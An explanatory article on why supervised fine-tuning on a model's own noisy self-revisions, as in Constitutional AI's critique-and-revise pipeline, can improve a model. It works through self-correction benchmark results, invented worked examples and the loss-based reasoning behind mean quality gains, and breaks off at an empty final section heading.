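# Why noisy self-revisions can still improve a model when used as training data

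## What is a self-revision, and how does it become training data?

A self-revision is an answer that a language model produces by rewriting its own earlier answer to the same request. A developer can collect many of these rewrites and train a model on them, so that it gives something like the rewritten answer on its first try. This method is attractive because it needs few or no human-written answers, but the rewriting model makes mistakes. Some rewrites fix a mistake, some change nothing important, and some make a good answer worse. Training on this mix of rewrites can still improve a model under certain conditions.

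### Sampling, fine-tuning and scoring

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes text generation as sampling among possible next words.

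Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers. How much they differ depends partly on the rule for drawing tokens. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Large Language Models* give an example with the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most likely token leads to the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Drawing from the full list of probabilities can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". Drawing from only the most likely tokens, which together hold 90 percent of the probability, leads to a remark about the city's architecture. Developers also set a temperature, which flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. Any answer, or any rewrite of it, is thus one draw out of many that the model might have produced.

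Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, write its loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the target answer and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. For each answer, this term is a sum over tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the target, so SFT trains the model to reproduce poor answers in the same way as good ones.

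The starting model is the model just before this training begins. During training it is called the student, and the model that produced the training answers is called the teacher. The teacher may be an earlier copy of the student.

Developers can use a preference model or a verifier to judge answers without asking a person each time. A preference model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It can then score any single response for quality or harmlessness. A verifier accepts or rejects a response. It may be an answer key in mathematics, a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves as it should) or a model acting as judge.

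### From a prompt to a training pair

The best-known recipe for training on self-revisions comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in the Anthropic paper *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model that they had trained, using human ratings, only to be helpful. They then gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

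The original response is the model's first answer to a prompt. Here the model cheerfully agrees and recommends VeryEasyHack, an app it made up. The researchers then append a critique request, a fixed instruction to identify ways in which the last response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model continues the text with a critique, its written account of what is wrong with the original response. In this case, the critique is that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers next append a revision request, which asks the model to rewrite the response without the harmful content. In the resulting revision, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

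The model has the whole conversation so far as input when it writes the revision. To make a training example, the researchers join the user's first question directly to the revision and drop the original response, the critique and both requests. The result looks like an ordinary conversation in which a user asks for help with a break-in and the assistant advises against it in its first reply. In symbols, the teacher samples a revision *r* from its probabilities given the prompt *x*, the original response *y*, the critique *c* and the instructions. The student trains to lower −log *p*(*r* | *x*), with only the prompt as input.

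The joined pair has the same form as the first question and answer, so the researchers could put it through the critique and revision steps again, and they did so several times per prompt. For each pass, they randomly chose one of 16 principles, each a matched pair of critique and revision instructions that stresses some aspect of harm. Together, the principles make up the "constitution" of the paper's title. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, or the reverse, so the researchers placed a few worked examples before the task to counter this. If critiques written in place of revisions stayed in the training data, they would teach a student model to answer users with critiques.

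Bai and colleagues used one model to write the revisions and trained another on them. The second was a pre-trained model, which had so far learned only to predict text, and they mixed ordinary helpful answers into its fine-tuning data so that it would stay useful. A round is one full cycle of generating revisions, training on them and using the trained model for the next cycle. One round can include several revisions of the same answer. The wifi answer, for example, could be revised four times before any training took place.

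Methods differ in how they use the critique. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. In the prompts of *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the critique is presented as an impartial judge's comments, and the model has to revise a dialogue reply, a summary or an answer in line with them.

Some methods keep the text between the prompt and the revision in the training data. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to produce a draft, a remark on the draft, and a revision. The trained model then tends to write out its revisions at great length, and it needs a second phase of training to cut its answers to about half that length. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) keeps the critique because its method aims to teach the model to criticise answers. The simpler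 pipeline removes the draft and critique to train a student that gives the better answer on the first attempt.

### Why a rewrite can beat the original

It may seem odd that training on a model's own revisions could improve that model or a closely related one. If the model could write the better answer, why didn't it do so at the start?

The model has the same parameters when it writes the draft and the revision, but its input differs. In the wifi example, the first input is a request for help, given to a model trained to be helpful. The second adds a draft with a visible fault, a written description of the fault, and an instruction to remove it. The model could have advised against hacking in response to the request alone, but that answer was unlikely until the input included these additions.

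Sometimes the reviser's input includes information that the model could not have worked out from the prompt. He and colleagues use a single model as both generator and reviser, and check its first answer against an answer key. If the answer was wrong, the reviser's input includes the sentence "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." If it was right, the input asks for a rephrasing instead. Zhang and colleagues go further by giving the model an expert's answer to use as a reference while it repairs its own failed attempt. On two visual tasks where their models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, had almost no success unaided, this let the models repair more than 56 percent of their failures. When the researchers removed the target answer from the revision instruction, the 3-billion-parameter model repaired under 3 percent, while models of 32 and 72 billion parameters still repaired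 over 94 percent. These results suggest that, for small models, most of a revision's advantage may come from the information supplied to them.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term privileged information for any signal that is available during training but not when the model is used, such as an answer key, hints, or descriptions of earlier failures. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) likewise describes a teacher that works from signals the student will not have when answering. Training on revisions is an attempt to build the benefit of these extra inputs into the student's parameters, so that the student can do without them.

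The idea predates the current methods. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it as context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave as though a certain prompt preceded every conversation, so that the prompt can be removed. This was done partly because a long prompt takes up room in the model's limited input and requires extra computation each time. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) treated the technique as a general way of learning. The added context is one fixed text in the classic case, but in self-revision it is a draft and critique that change from prompt to prompt.

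This kind of training can transfer only so much. Su and colleagues point out that a student cannot recover anything that depends only on information missing from its input. They trained a software agent to match the behaviour of a copy of itself that had a task-specific instruction in its input. In one of their examples, the instructed copy fetched a user's music recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. The trained agent, working without the instruction, kept the short two-step form and the confident ending, but it queried playlists instead of recommendations and submitted a variable it had never assigned.

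The agent in this example had learned by on-policy self-distillation, an existing method that Su and colleagues criticise and propose to replace. It differs from SFT on finished revisions because it matches token probabilities along the student's own attempts. An agent's early errors also spoil its later steps, a problem that a single written answer may avoid. The same reasoning still applies to SFT on revisions. Advice against break-ins follows from a rule that applies to many prompts, and a student can learn the rule from examples. A revision that is right only because the reviser had the answer key to one problem gives the student one correct solution, which will help with other problems only to the extent that it shows a method that works on them.

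### Three uses for a revision

A developer can run the pipeline while a user waits and show that user the revision, without changing the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Madaan and others as one that repeatedly revises answers using feedback. Each question requires several passes of generation instead of one, and the user gets that particular revision whether it is good or bad.

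The same revision can serve as an SFT target without any user reading it. It becomes one of thousands of examples, and the student's answers to new prompts depend on what those examples have in common and on how the student learns from them. A revision too unreliable to show to anyone might still be of some use in training, so the average quality of revisions needs to be distinguished from the quality of any single one.

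The developer can also combine the original response and the revision into a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train on the contrast between the two responses, whereas SFT trains on the revision alone.

### An invented batch of 1,000 revisions

To illustrate these differences, suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each with one original response and one revision, and a perfectly reliable judge can tell how much better or worse each revision is than its original. The figures in this example are invented.

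| Revision compared with the original | Number | Change in quality, each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 600 | +1 | +600 |
| Equal | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse | 150 | −2 | −300 |
| All revisions | 1,000 | | +300 |

The mean gain is the average quality of the revisions minus the average quality of the original responses, on the same prompts and the same scale. In this batch it is 300 divided by 1,000, or 0.30. A bad revision lowers quality by twice as much as a good one raises it, but the mean gain is still positive because good revisions are four times as common.

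A user who received one of these revisions at random would have a 15 percent chance of getting a worse answer than the model's first one. A developer who used the batch for SFT without filtering it would train on all 1,000 revisions, including the 150 bad ones, with no labels to identify them.

The table also doesn't show whether the 150 failures come from random or systematic error, and the mean gain is 0.30 in either case. Random error varies from sample to sample and can't be predicted from the prompt, so a second run over the same prompts would spoil a different set of answers. Systematic error recurs in the same direction on a recognisable kind of prompt, as when a reviser deletes the dose from every answer about medicines.

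## How unreliable is a model's revision of a single answer?

The figures in the invented batch were chosen to give a positive mean gain, but real revisions don't always produce one. Researchers usually test this by giving a model questions with known answers and comparing its accuracy before and after it revises. They call the process intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information about its first answer. Their results range from large losses to large gains, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the request.

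### The 2023 experiment and the reply to it

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined some encouraging earlier reports of self-correction. The tests included grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in view. It could go through this cycle twice.

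The earlier studies used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a model never revised a right answer. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on GSM8K and from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA. But the rule prevents accuracy from falling and gives the model more attempts at the questions it got wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that started at 75.8 percent and then guessed blindly among the options it hadn't tried would reach about 88 percent after two retries.

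When Huang and colleagues took the answer key away, the gains disappeared. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

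The GPT-4 and Llama-2 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so a drop of two or three points could be chance, though the largest drops could not. The researchers concluded that the models were poor judges of their own reasoning. They also noted that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking a model to criticize its answer can easily push it towards one of them.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports a different problem in an earlier result on a constrained writing task, where the revision prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. With the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. This flaw matters less to a developer collecting training data than to someone testing self-correction, because a revision that is better only thanks to fuller instructions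 is still a better answer for a student model to learn from.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the wording of the requests had pushed models to change their answers. In one example, a model is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chooses "field". It switches to "tropical forest" when asked to find problems with that answer, on the grounds that snakes also live in forests, but keeps "field" when asked to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one.

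Liu and colleagues set two conditions for successful revision. The request should be neutral, without phrases such as "find problems", and the temperature should be zero, so that random sampling doesn't change the model's judgment of its first answer. Under these conditions, revision raised four models' average accuracy across a set of benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.1 points. With Huang and colleagues' wording, three of the four models lost accuracy, and Llama 3.1 fell from 73.8 to 62.1 percent. Liu and colleagues compare a neutral review to asking a model to reason step by step, since both give it more text to work from before it gives a final answer.

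Wording clearly matters, but these gains are small and reported without error bars. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92 to 76.00 percent, is a difference of one question. Temperature can't explain all of the earlier losses, because Huang's team ran Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo at temperature zero and accuracy still fell.

Other evidence suggests that models can notice errors unaided. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model begin a solution, had another model plant an error in it, and let the first model continue. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 96 percent without the planted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96 to 43 percent, and the small Command R7B from 88 to 11 percent. A planted error, such as a swapped multiplication sign, may be easier to spot than a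 model's own mistake. The models were also continuing an unfinished solution rather than revising a finished answer.

### RefineBench

The 2023 experiment used models that are now out of date, and it marked each answer only as right or wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including university essay questions and questions from the California bar exam. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Each model gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times.

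Most models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final pass rate was the highest, but it had risen only from 29.5 to 31.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.1 points. The proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. Some models improved more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

The same models did far better when the researchers told them which criteria they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7 to 98.4 percent. When the researchers instead supplied the full checklist without explaining how to meet it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent. Lee and colleagues infer that models can often fix a fault but struggle to identify what needs fixing. A checklist also contains information about the desired answer that the model couldn't have worked out from the question, which may explain part of the improvement.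 The critique requests in Constitutional AI name the kind of fault to look for, so they fall somewhere between a checklist and a bare request to improve.

Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will fix its mistakes. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether models obey constraints when they use software tools, the models received detailed reports of their violations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 65 percent of those violations.

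### Right answers kept and wrong answers repaired

A short formula explains how the same reviser can help in one place and do harm in another. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *k* the share of right answers that stay right after revision, and *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs. Then

new accuracy = *a*·*k* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

If a fraction *a* of the first answers are right, and the reviser keeps a fraction *k* of the right answers and repairs a fraction *r* of the wrong ones, the new accuracy is *ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*. Suppose a reviser keeps 95 percent of right answers and repairs 15 percent of wrong ones. If the first answers are 80 percent right, the new accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79, a loss of one point. If they are 40 percent right, it is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.47, a gain of seven points. The same reviser does worse in the first case because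 it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when *a* = *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*), which is 0.75 for this reviser.

DeepSeek-R1's first revision on RefineBench gives real values for the formula. Before the revision, 45.3 percent of the judgements were "correct". The revision preserved 42.7 percentage points of these, lost 2.6, and turned only 1.4 points from incorrect to correct, so *k* is about 0.94 and *r* about 0.03. The model left most of its work unchanged, including the faults. *ATLAS* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a loop where a model criticises its draft and revises only if it finds the draft wrong. On most questions, the model accepted its first draft.

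Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the formula repeatedly to model successive revisions of the same answers. They call *k* the confidence level and *r* the critique score. If both stay constant, accuracy approaches *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*), the value at which losses and repairs balance, and each pass multiplies the remaining distance to that value by *k* − *r*. For the reviser above, that factor is 0.80. Accuracy that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.47, then 0.526, and on towards 0.75, while accuracy that starts at 0.80 falls towards 0.75. The model's parameters never change in this process, so the theory does not directly describe repeated training.

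The predicted curves fitted five rounds of revision well in experiments with eight models, but *k* and *r* don't always stay constant as assumed. In DeepSeek-R1's second revision in RefineBench, *k* dropped to about 0.57 and *r* rose to about 0.14.

A developer also can't assume that *r* carries over from one model to another. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, compared three older models on harder GSM8K problems. The two weaker models repaired 27 and 29 percent of their errors. The strongest repaired 5 of its 30, or 17 percent, perhaps because it had already avoided the easy arithmetic slips and its remaining errors were misunderstandings of the problem. The difference could also be due to chance, since the strongest model made only 30 errors.

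### Unreliable or worse on average

Revisions are unreliable if a substantial share of them make the answer worse, so that nobody can safely trust any single one. They are worse on average if the mean gain across the whole batch is negative. A batch can be unreliable and still better on average, like the invented one, in which 15 percent of the revisions make the answer worse. The argument for training on noisy revisions depends on having a batch of this kind, so it doesn't apply to revisions that are worse on average.

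*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studies 29 open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available. A good pair of examples from the study is a small Llama model on GSM8K and a much larger Llama model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
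| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected 35 percent of their errors. The small model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the large model's rate, yet only the small model's revisions were better on average than its original answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean gain was about 0.26 for the small model and −0.01 for the large one.

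The small model's 17 percent accuracy on its first answers is suspiciously low. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang reports 22 percent on GSM8K, where Liu and colleagues measured 84 percent. The scoring program counts any answer it can't parse as wrong, so some of the apparent corrections may have fixed only the format. The table is therefore more reliable as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a measure of how well these models correct their mathematics.

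Across the study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. In a separate BoolQ test of five wordings of the revision request, all five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. This supports the advice about neutral requests, but neutral wording doesn't always improve accuracy.

### Where newer models gain

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. The study tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at zero temperature. Revision improved the models' pooled score on every benchmark. Neither this study nor Zhang's includes the strongest commercial models of autumn 2026, so the results may not describe how well those models revise.

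The gains were largest on a logic task that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, where an answer is easier to check than to find. Mistral Large's score on this task rose from 35 to 65 percent, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of the answers from right to wrong. That share reached 13 percent on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. The researchers also had two other models rate how easy the answers were to check in each part of a reasoning benchmark, and the parts with higher ratings tended to show larger gains.

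Revising its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the logic task by 18 points but made it worse at Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. The model replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, whether or not the first clue was good. A developer who tested this model's revisions only on logic problems would misjudge their value as training data for word games.

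It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the critique. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, gave 13 open-weight models up to ten attempts at each problem and stopped as soon as a verifier accepted the answer. On olympiad mathematics, the average gain was 20.7 points from retrying without feedback, 24.7 with the model's own feedback, and 36.9 with feedback from the best available other model. Because the verifier prevented right answers from being revised, *k* is 1 here and all of these gains were made with its help. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that a separate critique step helped in most settings, and most clearly for a very small model, whose score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 55.6 to 58.0 percent.

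Accuracy also gives equal weight to spoiled and repaired answers, which a developer may not want. On the open-ended questions of the reasoning benchmark that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 9.9 percent of all answers and spoiled 6.8 percent, a net gain of about three points. If each spoiled answer counted double, as in the invented batch, the mean gain would be negative.

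## Why might it be enough for revisions to be better on average?

If a batch of revisions has a positive mean gain, the basic argument for training on it has three premises:

1. The revisions are better, on average, than the original responses to the same prompts.
2. SFT trains a student to answer as the revisions do, with good and bad answers in the same proportions.
3. A model is better if its answers are better on average.

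Together, these imply that a student trained on the revisions will be better than the model that wrote the original responses, even if many revisions are worse than the originals.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) come close to stating this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. Their central assumption is that a model with feedback in its input, such as an error message, a critique or a correct solution, does at least as well on average as the same model without it. They add that if this were false, there would be no reason to expect the student, the model without feedback, to gain from imitating the model with it.

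Whether revisions are better on average has to be measured, and the results from Zhang show that they often are not. Judging a model by its average quality is a choice, and a poor one where a rare bad answer does great harm. The claim about what SFT teaches, by contrast, follows mathematically in an ideal case.

### What an ideal student learns

Suppose a model gives one of two drafts in reply to a prompt, a careless one 60 percent of the time and a careful one 40 percent of the time. A reviser turns the careless draft into a good answer in half of cases and the careful draft in 90 percent. Someone who sees only the prompt and the final revision will find a good answer in 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 66 percent of cases. The revision distribution is this overall set of probabilities, the reviser's output averaged over the drafts that the model might have written. With critiques included, the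 probability of a revision *r* for a prompt *x* is

*q*(*r* | *x*) = Σ *p*₀(*y* | *x*) · *C*(*c* | *x*, *y*) · *R*(*r* | *x*, *y*, *c*)

where the sum runs over all drafts *y* and critiques *c*, and *p*₀, *C* and *R* are the probabilities of the draft, the critique and the revision. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, wrote down a sum of this kind for computer programs, with feedback from people and a filter that kept only programs that passed their unit tests. Zhang and colleagues use a similar one in which an expert's answer takes the place of the critique.

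The student sees only *x*. Its average SFT loss on revisions of that prompt is

−Σ *q*(*r* | *x*) log *p*(*r* | *x*) = H(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

Here H(*q*) is the entropy of the revisions, which measures how varied they are and doesn't depend on the student. KL(*q* ‖ *p*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities *p* are from *q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives each answer exactly as often as the reviser does.

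Training on the revisions also teaches the student to give the bad answers. Suppose that 15 percent of the revisions of some prompt are bad, and that all the bad ones are identical, as are all the good ones. A student that gives the bad answer 15 percent of the time has a loss of 0.423, while a better student that gives it only 5 percent of the time has a higher loss of 0.493.

If *Q*(*r*) is the quality of an answer, the student's expected quality is Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) *Q*(*r*), which equals the mean quality of the revisions when *p* equals *q*. If the original responses in the invented batch average 5.00 on the judge's scale, the revisions average 5.30, and so does an ideal student, despite the 150 failures among its training examples. The difference between two averages doesn't depend on how the items are paired, so the student's answers don't need to correspond to particular drafts.

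A student that memorised all 1,000 revisions would also average 5.30 on those prompts. To reach that average on new prompts, it has to learn how the reviser tends to answer, and the derivation doesn't guarantee it will.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the corresponding result for single tokens. When a teacher has information that the student lacks, the student does best by matching the teacher's probabilities averaged over all possible values of the hidden information. Even then, some loss remains if the hidden information affects the teacher's choice, and the student's probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's are on average.

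A teacher's answers can be useful as finished examples even when its advice on the student's own attempts is not. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a teacher is always right and the student learns nothing from its advice. The task is to write ten digits, either all 0s or all 1s. A student that picks each digit at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and writes that digit ten times. If the student trains to match the teacher's next-digit probabilities along its own attempts, nothing changes, because at each position the student can't tell whether the teacher's digit is 0 or 1. Finished strings from the same teacher would be useful for SFT. Half would be all 0s and half all 1s, so a student could learn to pick the first digit at random and copy it nine times. The counterexample doesn't refute the derivation for SFT,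 because that derivation concerns finished answers.

### Training that stops partway

A real student rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so the argument also depends on whether a student that has moved only partway towards the revisions is already better. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) warns that some partial steps towards a teacher may not help, even if the teacher has a higher average reward.

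Agrawal and colleagues prove that small steps help under certain conditions. Their loss is forward cross-entropy, which is the SFT loss if a complete answer counts as a single choice. They assume that the student can represent a small move towards the teacher, and they use natural-gradient steps, which correct for how a model's parameters translate into probabilities. The student's probabilities then move in a straight line towards the teacher's, so if the teacher's average is higher by Δ, a small step of size η raises the student's average by about ηΔ.

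They also show that this can fail for reverse KL, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), which some self-distillation methods use. Their counterexample has three possible answers, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The figures below are invented to follow that pattern, and all use a step size of 0.1.

| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 0.400 |
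| Reviser | 60.0% | 1.0% | 39.0% | 0.605 |
| After a natural-gradient step on the SFT loss | 10.5% | 63.1% | 26.4% | 0.421 |
| After a natural-gradient step on reverse KL | 8.2% | 58.4% | 33.4% | 0.374 |
| After an ordinary gradient step on the SFT loss | 5.5% | 68.1% | 26.4% | 0.395 |

The reviser almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the reverse-KL step sharply lowers that answer's probability, and much of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. In the last row, an ordinary SFT gradient step, applied directly to the three scores from which the model computes its probabilities, also lowers the average at first. More steps would eventually bring the student to the reviser's 0.605, but a developer who stopped too early would have a worse model than before.

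This problem doesn't arise with an optimal teacher, which *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) defines as the student's own probabilities, reweighted so that better answers become more likely and worse ones less likely. For a single prompt, SFT on samples from this teacher moves the student in the same direction as training it directly for reward. The reviser in the table isn't an optimal teacher, because it gives bad answers more often than the starting model does. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) therefore judges a teacher by the change it causes in the student rather than by the teacher's own average reward.

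### The same average without training

A more basic difficulty is that a developer could get the same average improvement without training, by running the reviser on every user's request. The answers would come from the same revision distribution, so in the invented batch they would be 0.30 better on average, as they would be from an ideal student. This live revision doesn't depend on a student learning anything, and the developer can turn it off at any time. The derivation explains why training on noisy revisions can work, but it gives no reason to prefer training to live revision, so any advantage has to come from something else.

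One advantage of training on revisions is that the developer can remove bad ones first. If a perfect judge dropped the 150 failures, the other 850 revisions would have a mean gain of 600 / 850, or about 0.71. In experiments on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, He and colleagues found it essential to filter revisions for correctness before training on them. The same filter could protect users during live revision only if it worked on their questions, and answer keys usually exist only for prepared problems. Revisers that need an answer key or an expert's solution can't run on a new question that lacks one, so users can benefit from them only through training.

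Random errors can also partly cancel out during training, so the student ends up better than its training data, whereas in live revision each error reaches a user directly.

The developer also pays for the revisions only once. A live system that writes a draft, a critique and a revision generates three texts per request, while a trained student generates one. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues generated a draft, four critiques and four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, and two ordinary helpful answers to each of 135,296 others, or about 1.9 million texts in total. A live system with four revisions would generate eight more texts per request than the student, so the savings would cover the cost of the training data after roughly 240,000 requests. This calculation assumes that every text costs the same to generate and leaves out the cost of fine-tuning. For a service with few users,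 live revision could be cheaper.

Finally, the student needs no draft or critique when it answers. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes this as a way to "compile away" the need for feedback. The developer can still run a reviser on the student's answer afterwards. The student itself may not be better at revising, though. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), SFT on drafts and revisions improved first attempts, but the trained models often made no edits when given a chance to revise.

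### Conditions the argument leaves out

Even with a good reason to train, the three premises aren't sufficient. The argument also depends on these conditions:

- The developer measures quality on the right scale, and on the kinds of prompts that users will send.
- The revisions are better than the starting model's own answers, and not merely better than the original responses.
- The average doesn't hide rare, severe errors.
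- The student can learn the change and apply it to new prompts.
- The training process does no harm of its own.

A score can rise for reasons that have little to do with what the developer wants. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits the change in accuracy after revision into a part due to content, where the scoring program could read both answers, and a part due to format, where it could read only one. In its tests on small and mid-sized models, revision sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and almost all of the change came from format. A student trained on such revisions might learn to format its answers properly without getting better at reasoning. A gain on one measure may also come with a loss on another, as in Constitutional AI, where successive revisions scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

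The mix of prompts matters just as much. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 invented prompts are about medicines, and these include all 150 failures and 50 improvements. The mean gain is then −1.25 on the medicine prompts and about +0.69 on the other 800, so the batch still averages 0.30. But if more than about 35 percent of users' questions are about medicines, an ideal student will give users worse answers on average than the original model did.

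The mean gain compares revisions with the original responses, but training changes the starting model, which may not have written those responses. Suppose the originals average 5.00 and the revisions 5.30, as before, but the starting model already averages 5.50. Training it to imitate the revisions would lower its quality by 0.20 in the ideal case. A weak starting model, on the other hand, could improve from SFT on the original responses alone. Bai and colleagues started from a pre-trained model, and the result was more helpful and more harmless than that model but less helpful than the model that had written the revisions. Whether training "improved the model" depends on which of these two models the result is compared with.

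An average reflects severe errors only if the scale gives them enough weight and the sample includes them. Suppose one of the 150 failures is a dangerous instruction that should score −500 instead of −2. The total change then falls from +300 to −198, and the mean gain falls from 0.30 to about −0.20. A judge whose scale stops at −2 would still report 0.30. A careful judge who checks only 100 of the 1,000 revisions might also report 0.30, because that sample has a 90 percent chance of missing the dangerous one. If the student copied this error at the same rate, it would give a dangerous answer about 1,000 times in a million requests.

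A student may also fail to learn the change in a way that works on new prompts. Agrawal et al. used SFT to train models on 738 very hard math problems, and the models' scores fell on most tests of competition problems and similar sets. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the training examples too closely. He et al. found that the source of the answers also matters. On the Countdown puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 0.88 after SFT on answers from a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning, but only 0.605 and 0.617 after SFT on answers from two outside models, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that having answers close to the student's own way of writing matters more than having a strong teacher, though reinforcement learning may also have given the first source a better method for solving the puzzle.

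Even good training answers can leave a model slightly worse. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen3 model on written reference solutions to mathematics problems. The models' average scores on three competition tests fell from 37.1 to 35.9 percent, from 59.9 to 58.6, and from 62.6 to 62.3. Chance may explain part of these small drops, since most of the scores come from single training runs. In research on preference pairs, SFT on a model's own unrevised answers has also lowered its scores. Under the ideal derivation, this training should change nothing, because the model already gives those answers with the right probabilities. A real training run uses a limited sample and imperfect updates, so it can lower scores even when the data contain no systematic error.

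The break-even mean gain can therefore be greater than zero. As a rough formula, let *g* be the revisions' mean advantage over the starting model, *t* the share of it that carries over to new prompts, and *h* the quality that training itself costs. The student's net change is then

*t* · *g* − *h*

If *g* is 0.30, as in the invented batch, and *t* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.10, the student improves by 0.11. With the same *t* and *h*, a batch with a mean gain of 0.10 would make the student worse, because the break-even gain is *h* / *t*, or about 0.14.

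## Can a model trained on noisy revisions become better than the revisions?

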